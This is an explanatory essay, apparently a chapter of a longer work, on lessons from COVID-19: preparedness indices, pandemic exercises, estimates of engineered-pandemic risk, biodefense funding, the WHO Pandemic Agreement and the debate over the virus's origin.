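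People with other illnesses also suffered, though it is hard to say how many died as a result. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. After subtracting reported COVID-19 deaths, they found that a typical emerging economy had about 10 percent more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while advanced economies had almost no excess. They attribute the difference to disrupted health care, but some of the excess deaths must have been from untested COVID-19, and the records cannot separate the two.

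The United States entered the pandemic with serious gaps in its public health workforce and medical capacity. Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023) noted in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly* that state budget cuts had eliminated more than 55,000 jobs at local health departments. The country ranked 40th among 60 high-income countries in hospital beds per person and 38th in doctors.

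### Public cooperation

Staying home is much harder for a street vendor than for an office worker. The panel cited an analysis of more than 80 countries, which found that restrictions on movement did not reduce cases where many people worked informally. It concluded that people will follow stay-at-home orders only if they can work remotely and have enough money to get through the lockdown and enough trust in the government. Community health workers helped in some places because local people already knew them.

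In the United States, supporters of both parties at first approved of how health agencies were handling the pandemic. Approval then fell, especially among Republicans, who also became less likely to follow health advice. Nuzzo and Ledesma could not tell whether the public lost faith first or whether some politicians lost interest in fighting the virus and their supporters followed. Clearer advice from health officials might help if the public lost faith first, but would probably do little if people were following politicians.

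Officials had also made their own job harder by giving inconsistent advice and collecting poor data. School closures asked a large sacrifice of parents, and Americans argued about whether they slowed the virus. The federal government lacked the records to find out because it had no national database of which schools were closed.

### Vaccines in under a year

Vaccine development went much faster than most experts had expected. In April 2020 optimists thought a vaccine was at least 12 to 18 months away, but by July several candidates were in advanced trials. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2, less than 11 months after the virus's genome became public. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the previous record, had taken about four years in the 1960s. By the end of April 2021 health workers worldwide had given a billion doses.

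Much of this speed came from earlier preparation. Scientists drew on decades of research into HIV, Ebola and cancer vaccines. After the West African Ebola epidemic, governments and foundations set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to pay for vaccines against diseases that might cause epidemics. CEPI began funding COVID-19 candidates, including those from Moderna and Oxford University, as early as January 20, 2020, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases. By November, the US government's biomedical development agency had put $14 billion into vaccines, drugs and tests. That money let companies start manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Regulators also shortened their procedures.

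Clinical researchers also worked quickly. By June 2020 a large British trial called Recovery had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, helped patients and that hydroxychloroquine, which Trump had promoted, did not. Doctors could use dexamethasone immediately, without waiting for new factories.

Vaccines against other pathogens may take longer to develop than those for COVID-19. HIV research contributed some of the technology for COVID-19 vaccines, but after almost four decades it had not produced a vaccine against HIV.

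Getting the vaccines to people was much less successful. By spring 2021 high-income countries had secured enough doses to cover their populations twice over, while fewer than 1 percent of people in the poorest countries had received a dose. COVAX, an international program for sharing vaccines, had planned to buy and deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and had shipped 30 million by mid-March. The panel thought COVAX could have secured more doses with earlier funding. It also noted that a surge of cases in India, a major vaccine manufacturer, had limited the country's exports.

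The pandemic's deadliest year, 2021, came after scientists had developed effective vaccines. WHO attributes that year's peak to deadlier variants such as Delta and to severe strain on health systems. Faster vaccine distribution would have protected more people from both.

### The index that ranked the United States first

In October 2019, the same month as Event 201, NTI, the Johns Hopkins center and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, using public information about prevention, detection, response, health systems, international commitments and wider political and social risks. The United States came first with 83.5, followed by Britain with 77.9. The world average was 40.2. On February 27, 2020, when the virus was already spreading undetected across the United States, Trump held up a copy at a White House briefing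 and said, "We're rated number one."

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared the Index ranking with countries' performance in the pandemic. It ranked 36 rich and middle-income countries by cases, deaths, tests and recoveries as of May 15, 2020. Countries with better Index ranks tended to do worse. New Zealand, 35th in the Index, came first. The United States came 32nd, Britain came 35th, and the Netherlands, which was third in the Index, came last.

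The study is weaker than its title suggests. Its table lists 124 percent of New Zealand's patients as recovered but fewer than 1 percent of Britain's, so the countries were counting recoveries differently. South Korea lost points for doing few tests per person, although it had few cases. May 2020 was also too early for a fair comparison, because the virus had reached some countries much sooner than others. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that in large European Union countries and Britain, higher index scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic. By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates.

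Two further problems make well-prepared countries look worse than they were. They often have better laboratories and records, so they count more of their COVID-19 deaths. They also tend to have older populations, and age was the most important risk factor for death. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for these problems one at a time. Before correction, each 10 percent increase in Index score was associated with about 3 percent more reported deaths per person 300 days after a country's first case. Correcting for missing deaths changed this to 7 percent fewer deaths, and also correcting for age changed it to 10 percent fewer, although the uncertainty range for that last figure just reached zero.

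In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) calculated how many people would have died in each of 183 countries if every age group had the same COVID-19 death rate as in the United States. They then divided each country's excess deaths by that number. The average ratio worldwide was 1.79. Among countries with similar incomes, every 5 extra points on the Index were associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, or about 12 percent of the average. The 2019 and 2021 editions of the Index gave almost the same result.

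But the relationship disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from WHO or The Economist. Their main figures came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center in Seattle. They argued that the other two sources relied more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which poor countries often undercount. They may be right, but the institute's own paper, *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, had death counts for only 74 countries and territories and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. If that model predicted more deaths in countries with weak institutions, some of the apparent benefit of preparedness could come from the model. Some members of Ledesma's team also worked at NTI, which helped to create the Index.

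Jang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using only countries with complete death records. Across all 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship mostly disappeared when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately. They concluded that the Index was better at measuring a country's general wealth and institutional strength than at predicting which of two similar countries would do better. A real effect is harder to detect in small groups of similar countries, so the result does not prove that preparation was useless.

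PHCC, a public health research center in New Zealand, reported that higher Index scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with it in island countries. The Index may have given too little credit for the ability to close borders.

### The defense of the Index

NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* (April 2020) said that ranking first in the Index had never meant the United States was ready, because no country was. The Index had also ranked it 175th for access to health care and given it a score of zero for public confidence in government. In a later article, NTI's experts pointed out that South Korea and Thailand had similar resources and used them better.

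The first part of this defense is fair, since the score of 83.5 compared the United States with other countries, and the Index's main finding was that the whole world was poorly prepared. But the United States scored zero for public confidence and still came first, so the total gave that weakness too little weight. The lowest of its six category scores, 73.8 for health systems, was still the highest in the world. The argument that the country failed to use its resources is harder to test, because anyone can say that after a bad result.

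The evidence supports giving more weight to politics and institutions. The category for political, social and economic risks was the only part of the Index associated with lower mortality in all three sets of death estimates. Within it, effective government had one of the strongest associations. In the main analysis, public confidence in government was also associated with lower mortality after adjustment for income, but trust in the government's medical advice was not. Among 57 high-income countries, the United States ranked 30th in the political, social and economic risk category and had the 41st-lowest death ratio.

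The Independent Panel noted that WHO's assessments of preparedness had also failed to predict performance. It wanted future assessments to examine how a system works under stress. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* suggested that simple rules of thumb might serve policymakers better than a single combined score.

### What the exercises had foreseen

The exercises of the previous two decades had anticipated many of these failures:

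| Problem | In the exercises | In the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden spread | Half of the people infected in Clade X had few or no symptoms | Early testing concentrated on sick travelers from Wuhan |
| Protective equipment | In Crimson Contagion, American factories could not make enough | The world was about 40 percent short by March 2020 |
| Federal and state leaders | Players in Dark Winter faced a closed Texas border | States adopted different control measures |
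| Diagnostic tests | Designers often overlooked them | The CDC's first kits failed |
| Political leadership | No president sidelined his own health agency | The CDC stopped its press briefings in March |
| Vaccines | Clade X went more than 20 months without one | Britain authorized one in under 11 months |

The exercises also misjudged how the public would behave. In Dark Winter, Americans wanted far more vaccine than the government had, but in 2021 the United States had plenty and millions of people refused it. Dark Winter had warned that leaders could not end an epidemic without public trust, and Event 201 had covered false information, but neither exercise examined what would happen if following health advice became a matter of party loyalty.

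Organizers would have had difficulty writing a president who rejected expert advice into an exercise. They needed senior officials to take part, and those officials came to practice making decisions. If the fictional president had ignored them all, the officials would have had little to do, and the exercise might have looked like an attack on whoever was in office.

Planners had less excuse for neglecting testing. Kelly Wroblewski, who worked for the Association of Public Health Laboratories, had taken part in the Crimson Contagion exercise a few months before she learned that the CDC's test kits did not work. She told Scientific American that simulations often overlooked how complicated laboratory testing was. Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development thought biosecurity experts had focused too much on vaccines. In his view, they had plans for stopping an outbreak while it was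 small and for ending it once a vaccine arrived, but paid too little attention to the months between, when health departments must test, trace, isolate and treat very large numbers of people.

Better scenarios might not have helped much, however, because governments had left many known problems unsolved. Think Global Health, an online magazine, observed that experts had warned for 20 years about many of America's failures, including mask shortages and confusion about who was in charge. Internationally, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions published 16 reports on how to prepare for a pandemic between the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations.

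## 2020 to 2025: how experts turned COVID-19 into warnings

While COVID-19 was still spreading, specialists in catastrophic risk began to use it as evidence about worse diseases. They argued that a natural virus that killed fewer than 1 percent of the people it infected had overwhelmed response systems in most countries, so a deadlier virus, or one released deliberately, could do far more harm. *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, illustrates the argument with a hypothetical pandemic like COVID-19 but 10, 20 or 50 times as lethal.

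The pandemic severely tested how hospitals, governments and suppliers cope with a new disease, so it is good evidence of vulnerability. It provides little evidence of how likely an attack is, since almost nobody who has studied COVID-19 thinks it was one. People who cited the pandemic as a warning did not always distinguish vulnerability from the likelihood of an attack.

### How much worse a pandemic could be

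Much worse viruses exist. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former officials, pointed out in *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021) that smallpox is more contagious than COVID-19 and 30 to 100 times more lethal. The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) added that the COVID-19 virus belonged to a well-studied family and mutated more slowly than many others. Most of the 26 virus families that infect people are less well understood or harder to control. Beth Cameron, who had returned to the White House to run its restored global health security directorate, called COVID-19 "a moderate pandemic" in the *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2021).

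A virus ten times as lethal as COVID-19 would not necessarily kill ten times as many people. Ten times WHO's estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths is 221 million, but that many would die only if the more lethal virus infected as many people. The White House plan lists 11 serious outbreaks since 1918, and some of the most lethal diseases on the list killed few people. SARS killed 774 and MERS 875, although both killed a much larger share of their patients than COVID-19 did. When a disease makes most infected people visibly ill, health workers can find cases more easily, and frightened people keep their distance. But HIV, which people can pass on for years before they feel ill, had killed 32.7 million. The worst case is a very lethal disease that can also spread before symptoms appear.

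A 2022 exercise gave some reason to doubt that governments would act sooner against an obviously worse disease. In Catastrophic Contagion, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran with the Gates Foundation, experienced health leaders faced a fictional epidemic that mainly harmed children. According to the center's *Lessons from the exercise*, they still disagreed about whether to restrict travel or close schools, even though all of them had lived through COVID-19. The evidence is modest, since this was a small group discussing an invented disease, but it suggests that cabinets probably would not agree within days.

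### The Munich exercise

Another exercise showed how a lethal disease might look mild at first. In March 2021 NTI and the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders, brought 19 senior people together online. They included Cameron, George Gao of China's disease control agency, Michael Ryan of WHO and the head of a company that makes DNA to order. Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise. *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, 2021) describes the scenario, in which an unusual monkeypox virus appears in the fictional country of Brinia and existing vaccines do not work against it. The players learned only in the third stage that terrorists had infiltrated a civilian laboratory and released an engineered strain.

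| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths | Deaths per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5, 2022 | 1,421 | 4 | 0.3 |
| January 10, 2023 | 70 million | 1.3 million | 1.9 |
| May 10, 2023 | 480 million | 27 million | 5.6 |
| December 1, 2023 | 3.2 billion | 271 million | 8.5 |

In the scenario, an official who divided deaths by cases in June 2022 would have put the fatality rate at about a thirtieth of its final level. Early figures can be misleading in real epidemics too, because patients die some time after they become infected, while the number of new cases keeps growing. Yassif and colleagues therefore wanted each government to agree in advance on "triggers", conditions that would start its response before deaths mounted. They called this a "no-regrets" approach, meaning that a government accepts some false alarms. Countries in the scenario that shut down mass gatherings early did better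 than those that waited, but the designers had written that result into the story. Like the million deaths in Dark Winter, the 271 million deaths are not a forecast, because the designers also chose the virus.

The report also recommended a graded international alert system, a fund for preparedness in poorer countries and a UN mechanism for investigating outbreaks of unknown origin. NTI wrote these proposals after the event and did not ask the players to endorse them.

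### Toby Ord's estimate

The best-known estimate in this debate came from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In his book *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. Ord had finished the text before the outbreak became known, so COVID-19 did not influence either estimate, but many readers encountered the book and the pandemic in the same month.

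Ord explained his reasoning in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 percent chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99^2,000, or about 1 in 500 million. With a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, it would be about 37 percent. The natural risk is therefore probably no higher than 1 in 2,000 per century. Ord accepted that this reasoning works less well for pandemics than for asteroids because people now mix across continents far more than they used to, though medicine has also improved.

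No such record exists for engineered diseases. Ord shared the older view that a human designer could aim to make a disease deadlier than evolution would favor. He guessed that more of the risk came from small groups than from states. Techniques that once required the best scientists in a field soon become available to students, so more people are able to misuse them. A long history without a catastrophe is therefore less reassuring, because it mostly reflects the choices of the far fewer people who were then able to cause one.

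These are reasons to put the engineered risk above the natural one, but they do not produce the figure of 1 in 30. *Exaggerating the risks part 13*, a critical essay, argues that Ord gives too little support for either estimate. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord said his numbers were meant to show the right order of magnitude. Other researchers disagree with him even about the order of magnitude. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites estimates of the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe this century that run from just over 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

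Secrecy is part of the difficulty. When interviewers asked Ord how much he had held back about the worst possibilities, he answered, "Quite a lot." He admitted that this leaves outsiders in an awkward position, because they should not simply trust someone who claims to know frightening things.

### Esvelt's thousands

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a House committee that, as far as anyone knew, nobody yet had a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands of people were likely to acquire one in the near future (Esvelt, 2021). In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, he estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to make a virus from its published genome (Esvelt, 2022).

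He started with the roughly 2,500 virology doctorates that American universities had awarded in 20 years. He added at least three times as many people from related fields to reach 10,000, then tripled that to 30,000 because the United States trains about a third of such scientists. He believed these people lacked knowledge of a virus that would cause a new pandemic. He worried that researchers hunting for dangerous animal viruses would find one and publish its genome to help the world prepare.

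This figure counts people by their qualifications, and some of them would fail at the work. Esvelt answered that published instructions increasingly replace tacit knowledge. He also pointed out that Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist, a trained virologist, had both skill and murderous intent. The biologist's program harmed nobody, but Esvelt thought that someone with the same training and resources would almost certainly get much further today.

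The share of skilled people who would want to start a pandemic matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is. A group of 30,000 would have about a 26 percent chance of including at least one such person if the share were 1 in 100,000, but only a 0.3 percent chance if it were 1 in 10 million. The events of 2020 don't show which figure is closer to the truth. Esvelt argued that even a tiny chance of a catastrophe is intolerable, as it is with nuclear war. He did not claim that one was "especially likely".

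The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense said that the weakness the United States showed during the pandemic would make attacks more likely. This is plausible for an enemy who weighs costs and benefits, but such an enemy would also have seen COVID-19 spread to every country, including its own. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report, treats COVID-19 as a "stress test" of disease detection and extends the warning to AI. Its strategy relies on the opposite effect to the one the Commission described, in which a country that can withstand an outbreak is a less attractive target. Esvelt thought the people most likely to release a pandemic virus were "zealots" who want mass death and would not be deterred by any threat of punishment. Good defenses might still deter some of them by making an attack look likely to fail.

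### Moonshots

The main American proposals after COVID-19 took the Moon landing as their model. The commission wanted about $10 billion a year for 15 kinds of technology, including vaccines prepared in advance for each type of virus, at-home tests, and cleaner indoor air. It said this program, together with its earlier recommendations on leadership and budgets, would "effectively end the era of pandemic threats by 2030". According to *Notes on Apollo report on biodefense*, some of the people who worked on the report came from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and time.

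The White House plan of September 3, 2021 also invoked the Apollo program, and it came with a budget of $65.3 billion over seven to ten years:

| Purpose | Cost in billions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | $24.2 | 37% |
| Drugs | $11.8 | 18% |
| Tests | $5.0 | 8% |
| Early warning and monitoring | $5.4 | 8% |
| American public health system | $6.5 | 10% |
| Protective equipment, cleaner buildings and supplies | $5.2 | 8% |
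| Preparedness abroad | $2.8 | 4% |
| Biosafety and biosecurity | $2.0 | 3% |
| Regulation and management | $2.4 | 4% |

The plan would cost $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year. COVID-19 had cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, including the value of lost lives and health, so a similar pandemic every 20 years would cost an average of $800 billion a year. The plan would pay for itself by preventing about 1 percent of that loss. The 20-year interval is pessimistic, but even if such a pandemic came only once a century, the plan would have to prevent only 4 to 6 percent of the loss. This is a good argument for spending money on preparedness, even without considering deliberate attacks, but it doesn't show that these particular projects would work.

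Esvelt's proposals relied less on vaccines, because an attacker could release a virus in several airports at once, and it might spread faster than anyone could make and deliver doses. He wanted a treaty against experiments that identify pandemic-capable viruses, and insurance that would make laboratories pay for the risks they create. He also wanted synthesis screening for all DNA orders, which he thought could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. He proposed routine genetic sequencing to detect anything spreading exponentially. Essential workers would have comfortable, reliable respirators so they could maintain supplies of food, water and power, and germicidal lamps would clean the air in shared buildings.

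Ord came to favor cleaner air and broad genetic sequencing too. In a later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he noted that both work against many pathogens, help with colds and flu in ordinary years, and give an attacker nothing to misuse. They also require little public cooperation, an advantage after a pandemic in which it broke down. The lamps still needed large trials, and fitting them in enough buildings would take years.

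### The case for ordinary public health

The White House plan set aside more than 60 percent of its money for vaccines, drugs and tests, and only a tenth for the public health system at home. It said the country's wider problems, including a weak public health workforce and poor data, would "need to be addressed separately". To anyone who thought those problems had caused most of the damage, these looked like the wrong priorities. NY1 (2021) reported that a group of Democratic senators had asked in July 2021 for at least $30 billion, and had blamed underinvestment in public health infrastructure as well as in research and medical supplies.

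The strongest support for this criticism came from the COVID Crisis Group, a team of 34 experts who heard from nearly 300 people. Its leader, Philip Zelikow, had directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission. The group had planned to hand its research to a national commission, but political disagreements kept one from being formed, according to the University of Virginia's *COVID Report Compares Pandemic to War, Reviews Nation's Response*. The group published the research itself in April 2023 as *Lessons from the Covid War*.

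Zelikow told the broadcaster NPR, in *What lessons have we learned from the COVID pandemic?* (2023), that the United States had the best science and had been willing to spend the most money, but had failed because officials did not know what to do or how to do it. He compared them to an emergency doctor with a dying patient, a textbook and a pile of cash. Without good tools, they fell back on blunt measures, such as long closures, that divided the country. Many people assumed that political conflict had caused the bad policy, but the group concluded that bad policy had caused much of the conflict. CIDRAP's *High-level group distills failures, successes of US COVID response* says the group found that Republican and Democratic states had at first closed and reopened much the same things.

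The commission cited Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine program, as proof of what ambitious technology programs can do. Zelikow said it was mainly a manufacturing and distribution program. Pfizer, he said, had developed its vaccine outside the program but used the program's help with production and delivery.

If competence was the main shortage, better vaccines would fix only part of the problem. An official who has investigated measles and flu every year will probably be more competent in a pandemic than one who has read a plan. The group proposed a new undersecretary for national health security and a global early-warning system, among other remedies, but neither would do much for a county health department that has lost half its staff. Advocates of new technology could reply that a cheap home test makes everyone's job easier, including a mediocre official's. Both sides could cite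 COVID-19 as evidence, and the sensible conclusion is that the plan favored science too heavily over public health.

### What the vaccines proved

Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines at a speed Ord called amazing. On a more hopeful reading, a society that can develop several vaccines within a year is more resilient than the warnings suggest, and people who feared engineered pandemics before 2020 should now be somewhat less worried.

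The White House plan recognized the rapid development of a COVID-19 vaccine as an achievement but described the virus as a relatively easy target. After almost 20 years of research on SARS and MERS, scientists already knew which protein to aim at and how to stabilize it. Companies then designed and tested a vaccine in 314 days. The plan's goal was to have a vaccine against any virus in 100 days, which in 2020 would have meant May. It also set targets of enough doses for all Americans within 130 days and for the world within 200.

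Manufacturing enough doses was harder than developing the vaccines. At the 2021 rate, Pfizer and BioNTech's five plants would have needed about three years to make 20 billion doses. If a dose one tenth the size worked equally well, the same plants would need less than four months. The vaccines are therefore good evidence that scientists can quickly develop a vaccine against a familiar kind of virus, but much weaker evidence that most of the world would get doses in time.

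### Whether warnings attract attackers

Some critics thought the warnings could be dangerous. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his organization had taken notice of biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The commission's belief that visible weakness invites attack also supports the critics' concern, since a report that lists a country's weaknesses makes them more visible.

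Esvelt discussed policy in public while keeping dangerous details out of circulation. This still spread the general message that one skilled person could kill millions. But silence would also be harmful, because legislators will not fund defenses against a threat that nobody describes. By 2022, a policy paper probably did little extra harm, because COVID-19 had already shown the world what a virus can do. Anything that told an attacker which virus to choose would do more harm.

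A more obvious side effect of the exercises was that they gave people another reason to distrust the organizations that would have to lead a response. NTI's scenario had set a fictional monkeypox attack on May 15, 2022, and doctors began finding real monkeypox cases in many countries that same month. Social media users treated NTI's report as proof of a plot, much as others had treated Event 201. NTI replied that the timing was a coincidence, that its advisers had offered several pathogens to choose from, and that the real strain was far milder than the fictional one.

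### What governments paid for

In March 2020 Ord warned that people learn from disasters only while the experience is still painful, perhaps for a couple of election cycles, as Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reported. Biosecurity specialists expected the usual cycle of panic and then neglect, and they planned to protect funding before memories faded. About four years later, Ord thought that even the panic had not come. He called spending on preparing for future pandemics disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

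In 2021, President Joe Biden's science adviser, Eric Lander, asked for at least $15 billion of the $65.3 billion to be included in the large budget bill that Democrats were negotiating, and said he was "very optimistic". The resulting law, the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, included no money for the plan. Biden had also asked for more than $80 billion over five years, which Congress did not approve either. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) reported progress on some of the plan's goals, but agencies had to pursue them largely with existing budgets and leftover COVID-19 money. In 2023, for example, the administration put $5 billion into better coronavirus vaccines and treatments, which was close to preparing for the last pandemic, as the plan had warned against doing.

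Changes to institutions were easier to win. Biden restored the White House directorate on his first day in office, and in December 2022 Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic policy. The World Bank set up a Pandemic Fund in 2022, much as NTI and the White House had proposed, and the fund awarded its first grants, worth $338 million, the following year. The international biosecurity organization that NTI had proposed launched in Geneva in 2024.

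Some of the gains did not last. Parts of the main American preparedness law expired in September 2023 because Congress did not renew them. In August 2025 the Trump administration began canceling 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA was the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. Zelikow wrote in 2023 that the United States was "no better prepared" than in early 2020. That was probably too harsh on laboratories and vaccine makers, which had learned a great deal, but fair about the government's ability to organize a response.

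### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The main international result was a treaty called the Pandemic Agreement. WHO's member states adopted it by consensus on May 20, 2025, after more than three years of negotiations, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). The United States took no part because President Trump had ordered its withdrawal from WHO that January.

The agreement deals mostly with the failures of supply and sharing that left poor countries waiting for vaccines. Under its central bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that joined the system would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they made during a pandemic. At least half of that share would be free and the rest affordably priced. The agreement also obliges countries to work toward spreading medical production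 more widely, which no earlier international agreement had done, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly why multilateralism needs more solidarity*. It gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

Negotiators left the details of the bargain to an annex, which countries must adopt before they can sign the agreement. The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that developing countries wanted anyone who received a pathogen or its genetic sequence to sign a contract on receipt, with enforceable duties to share the benefits. After COVID-19, these countries had little reason to rely on promises. According to WHO, the World Health Assembly extended the talks to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026.

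The annex also conflicts in part with Esvelt's warning, because it is meant to spread information about dangerous pathogens around the world quickly, and he wanted to keep some of that information from spreading at all. The two aims are compatible during an outbreak, when the virus is already spreading and every laboratory needs its genome, but not for viruses that scientists have found in animals or made in laboratories and that have not yet infected anyone.

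## 2020 to 2026: the origin dispute and laboratory policy

The origin of COVID-19 soon became the main subject in laboratory policy, although public health experts could learn most of the pandemic's lessons without knowing where the virus came from. If a research accident had started the pandemic, scientists would have caused the kind of disaster they were trying to prevent. The United States had paid for some of the coronavirus research at the laboratory under suspicion.

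On April 30, 2020, President Trump said he had seen evidence that gave him high confidence that the virus had leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The same day, the office of his intelligence director announced that agencies were still examining whether the outbreak began with a leak or a natural infection. In March, five scientists had written in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible. Their claim was too strong, because no outsider had seen the institute's records, and private messages released in 2023 showed that some of the five had taken a leak seriously while drafting the article.

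Many of Trump's opponents came to regard the leak theory as an excuse for his handling of the pandemic, while many of his supporters saw the scientists' dismissal of it as a cover-up. People who had worked on laboratory safety for years belonged to neither camp. In May 2021, Marc Lipsitch, the critic of the ferret studies, and 17 other scientists called in *Science* for a proper investigation of both a laboratory leak and a natural origin. President Biden ordered an intelligence review of the virus's origin that month.

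### The market

The best evidence for a natural origin comes from the Huanan market in Wuhan, where traders sold live wild animals. A team led by the biologist Michael Worobey mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019. The homes clustered around the market, even those of patients with no known connection to it. Inside the market, swabs positive for the virus were most common in the area where traders had sold live mammals. Another team found genetic traces of the virus and of raccoon dogs, which can catch and spread it, in the same stall. The original SARS virus had also reached people through the trade in live wild animals.

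Critics of the market-origin hypothesis say doctors looked first for patients who had been to the market, so they may have missed earlier cases elsewhere. Supporters reply that some hospitals had noticed the disease before anyone suspected the market. Critics also think an infected person could have brought the virus into the crowded market, and a swab from a stall cannot show whether an animal or a customer left the virus there. Officials cleared the market before anyone tested its raccoon dogs. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market's suppliers, whereas researchers found infected market animals within months of SARS appearing.

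The earliest known viruses also came in two forms. Supporters of a natural origin think each form passed from animals to people separately, which would be hard to reconcile with a single leak. But the two forms differ by only two mutations, so one could have developed from the other in people.

### The laboratory

The case for a laboratory incident is mostly that the Wuhan institute had the opportunity to cause one. It had one of the world's largest collections of bat coronaviruses, while the bats that carry the closest known relatives of the COVID-19 virus live hundreds of miles from Wuhan. Its staff did some coronavirus work at biosafety level 2, which offers little protection against a virus that spreads through the air. In 2018 it joined EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organization, in a proposal to study which bat viruses threatened people. The proposal included giving bat coronaviruses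 a feature similar to one that helps the COVID-19 virus infect human cells and is absent from that virus's known close relatives.

Supporters of a natural origin point out that the US military agency that received this proposal refused to fund it, and that nobody has shown that the work went ahead. More distantly related coronaviruses have acquired similar features naturally. Every virus the institute is known to have held was too different to have been the starting point. SARS also first appeared far from the bats that carried its ancestors. People who suspect a leak reply that a lack of records proves little when the Chinese government controls the records, and that the institute took its virus database offline in September 2019.

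A "laboratory-related incident" could mean that scientists altered the virus, that they grew a natural one and became infected, or that they caught it from a bat while collecting samples. Evidence against engineering does not count against the other two possibilities. The published evidence favors a market origin because it shows where early infections were concentrated, while the evidence for a leak shows mainly that one could have happened. Neither side has identified an infected animal or an infected laboratory worker from the weeks before the outbreak.

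### What "low confidence" means

American intelligence agencies divided along similar lines. In the table, the confidence level follows each conclusion:

| Agency | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural, low | Natural, low | No announced change |
| FBI | Laboratory, moderate | Laboratory, moderate | No announced change |
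| Department of Energy | Undecided | Laboratory, low | No announced change |
| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Laboratory, low |
| One other unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | No announced change |

In these assessments, confidence refers to the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the conclusion. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or from doubtful sources. Moderate confidence means that it is plausible and credibly sourced but not good enough for a firm judgment. An analyst might think a leak 60 percent or 90 percent likely and have low confidence in either estimate. In 2020, Germany's foreign intelligence service put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80 to 95 percent, as German newspapers revealed in March 2025, but that range does not show how good the evidence was.

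The CIA announced its new view two days after John Ratcliffe, who had long favored the leak theory, became its director. The review had begun under Biden, and officials said it was a fresh analysis of existing intelligence. The agency still considered both origins plausible. Counting how many agencies favor each origin is also not very useful, because the nine agencies share much of their information. In 2021 they agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

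A joint mission by WHO and Chinese scientists concluded in March 2021 that a laboratory incident was "extremely unlikely" to have caused the pandemic, but WHO's director-general said the team had not examined the possibility thoroughly enough. WHO then set up a permanent advisory group on the origins of new pathogens. In June 2025 the group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to infection from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not rule out a leak because China had not provided the information it had requested, including hundreds of viral sequences from early patients and details of the Wuhan laboratories' work and safety. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked to have their names removed from the report.

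### The hearings

In Congress, the dispute centered on Anthony Fauci, whose institute had given EcoHealth Alliance a grant that paid for work in Wuhan. Some of that work produced altered bat coronaviruses. In 2021, Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, accused Fauci of perjury for denying that he had funded gain-of-function research there. Fauci was using the narrow definition in P3CO, the government's 2017 review framework, while Paul was using the ordinary meaning of the words. The term's vagueness had troubled specialists for years. The viruses in the known experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic.

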